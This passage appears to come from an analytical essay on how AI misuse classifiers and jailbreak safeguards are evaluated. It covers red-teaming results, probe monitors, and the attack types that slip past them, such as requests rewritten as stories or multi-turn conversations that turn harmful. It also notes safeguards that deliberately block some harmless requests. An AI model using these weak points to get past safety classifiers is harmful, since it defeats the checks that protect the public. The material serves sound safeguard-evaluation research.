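In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on live traffic and against paid attackers. Its probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

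From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live exchanges without affecting what users saw. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

The paper contrasts this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design probably isn't responsible for most of the difference, because the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for comparison. The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

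| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust of the four, but finding only one vulnerability in it is weak evidence for that. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for two language models in sequence, that chance would be nearly 50%. The researchers also changed the payments and half the target questions before testing the last two systems.

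The count also depends on who is attacking. Expert testers outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that worked across the target questions against the system with two language models, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

For a repeatable test, the researchers used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training. This is a group-disjoint split by author, like the one Arango and colleagues used for tweets, although testers on either side of the split can still copy the same public template. The researchers set the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations rather than fitting them to the attacks. The best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. When they combined two classifiers, however, they chose the weights that worked best on the test set. This probably had little effect on combinations that included a probe,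 because equal weights did almost as well for them.

The difference in source between the two classes is a more serious problem. The testers asked about weapons, while most WildChat conversations are about other subjects. A classifier that flagged the subject rather than the harm could do well on both sets. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Harmless questions on the same subject as the attacks are therefore a better test of false positives than random conversations.

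### Google's probes for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts selected both the short attacks and the short harmless requests that resemble them. The probe the researchers chose for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of the harmless lookalikes.

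No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and every test set differs from the training data by design. The ordinary test prompts, for example, come from a different Google product. The researchers set the thresholds on validation data. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed by a simple linear probe, the chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they asked to classify the prompts.

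| Attacks | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Requests hidden in long code | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

A test with only short requests would have made the linear probe look usable. The paper gives a single test error for each classifier, 2.64% for the chosen probe. This average weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it is a poor measure of recall. The researchers chose this probe after comparing 16 classifiers on the test data, so its results may be slightly too good.

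The researchers made the long prompts by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. Of the 2,147 requests, 1,711 matched ones in the training data, and the researchers removed the matches. Otherwise, about four in five long attacks would have tested whether the probe recognised a familiar request in new surroundings. A search for exact copies of whole prompts would have missed this leak.

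These are research results rather than measurements of the deployed system, although Kramár and colleagues say the results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### What the three papers disclose

The table lists what the main text of each paper gives for its most important figures.

| Figure | Test data | Kept out of training | Threshold set on | Dates of test data |
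|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, over 95% of attacks refused | 5,681 jailbreak attempts | Jailbreak techniques | Jailbreak dataset, with limits on false positives | Not given |
| Sharma and colleagues, 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 live conversations | Not given | Other datasets | Not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 1.4% attack success | About 7,000 recorded exchanges | All exchanges by the same testers | WildChat | Not given |
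| Cunningham and colleagues, 0.05% flagged | Live traffic | Not given | Not given | December 2025 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, one high-risk vulnerability | 198,000 attempts by paid testers | New attacks on the finished system | Not given | Not given |
| Kramár and colleagues, 2% to 42% of attacks missed | Five kinds of attack | Test prompts and the requests inside long prompts | Validation data | Not given |

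All three papers explain where their harmful and harmless test items came from, but none of the main texts gives results by month or an estimate of how common harmful requests are in live traffic. The papers therefore handle shared groups better than dates. Because none of their figures comes from a simple random split, the figures are more informative than most academic scores for misuse classifiers.

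### System cards and product announcements

Developers also publish figures when they release or update a model, often in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

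A fallback rate of up to 5% of sessions isn't comparable with a flag rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of about 100 queries would have a 5% chance of at least one flag. Fable 5's filters also cover hacking, which Cunningham and colleagues did not test.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. This clearly benefits users, but a lower fallback rate doesn't by itself show that the classifier became more accurate, because raising the threshold or allowing more kinds of request would also reduce fallbacks. Measuring recall on the same attacks before and after the update would distinguish these explanations.

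In the system card covering Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It says it still deliberately blocks some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin. The lack of evidence of a critical jailbreak is more reassuring if people searched hard for one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a useful example of disclosing dates, though for tests of the model's own behaviour rather than of a misuse classifier. Six days after publication, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training. It also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Developers could include the same information with their classifier results.

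OpenAI did account for dates in another claim. Before releasing Astra, it said that retrospective tests suggested its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testing those safeguards is fairer than testing newer ones, which OpenAI could have designed with the incident in mind, but one incident is not enough to estimate recall.

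### The case for live traffic and paid attackers

Developers can reasonably reply that their strongest evidence comes from live traffic, so criticism of random splits doesn't apply to it. Live traffic has the right dates and the right mix of harmless requests, including subjects that no benchmark designer thought of. The flag rate from a month of this traffic predicts how often a classifier will interrupt users better than any result from a public dataset.

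Paid testers see how the finished classifier responds and change their attacks, as real attackers would, which even a time-ordered split can't reproduce. OpenAI likewise tests how its models respond to difficult requests from live use and from human red-teamers.

Red-teaming measures how hard it is to find a successful attack, not what share of real attacks a classifier catches. Once someone finds and shares a jailbreak, thousands of people can use it without repeating the work. A red-teaming report would count that jailbreak as one vulnerability, but its widespread use could greatly reduce the classifier's recall.

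### Why nobody knows recall on live traffic

Reviewers can read the exchanges that a classifier flags, but the harmful ones it misses are scattered among a huge number of unlabelled exchanges.

Suppose a classifier flags 500 exchanges out of a million, and reviewers find that 100 of the 500 are harmful. Its recall is 91% if it missed 10 other harmful exchanges and 50% if it missed 100, but its flag rate and precision are the same in both cases.

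Reviewers could settle the question by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but the sample would have to be very large. If they read n exchanges and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the share of harmful ones is below about 3/n. They would therefore have to read about 30,000 exchanges to rule out a rate above 100 misses per million, and about 300,000 to rule out a rate above 10 per million. Privacy rules may limit how much they can read, and reviewers may fail to recognise a well-disguised attack.

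Reviewers could save time by concentrating on exchanges that looked slightly suspicious. In the system tested by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the system eventually flagged 0.05%. The exchanges that were passed on but not flagged are a sensible place to look for misses. But they would not include attacks that the probe scored as harmless, and Biswas found that injection detectors gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero. This search can therefore prove that recall is lower than a developer believed, but not that it is high.

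### Official guidance

The UK government's guidance combines several kinds of evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Document evidence that they work, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks.
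4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders review that decision.

The six facts about a score belong in the third step, since a result on an existing dataset is hard to interpret without them. Results by month would also help with the fourth step, because they show how soon a developer needs to test again. The institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. A third party could check for shared templates in data that the developer can't publish.

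The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It estimates how much effort attackers would need to get past the safeguards and uses the estimate to inform deployment decisions. This approach makes good use of red-teaming and doesn't require a recall figure for live traffic. Its conclusion still depends on whether the testers resemble real attackers, and it needs revising when someone publishes an easier method of attack.

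In the United States, NIST released draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), for public comment in January 2025. The AI Security Institute addressed technical standards again in October 2026, describing the practices it considers most urgent for frontier AI developers and how it will work with industry to develop them.
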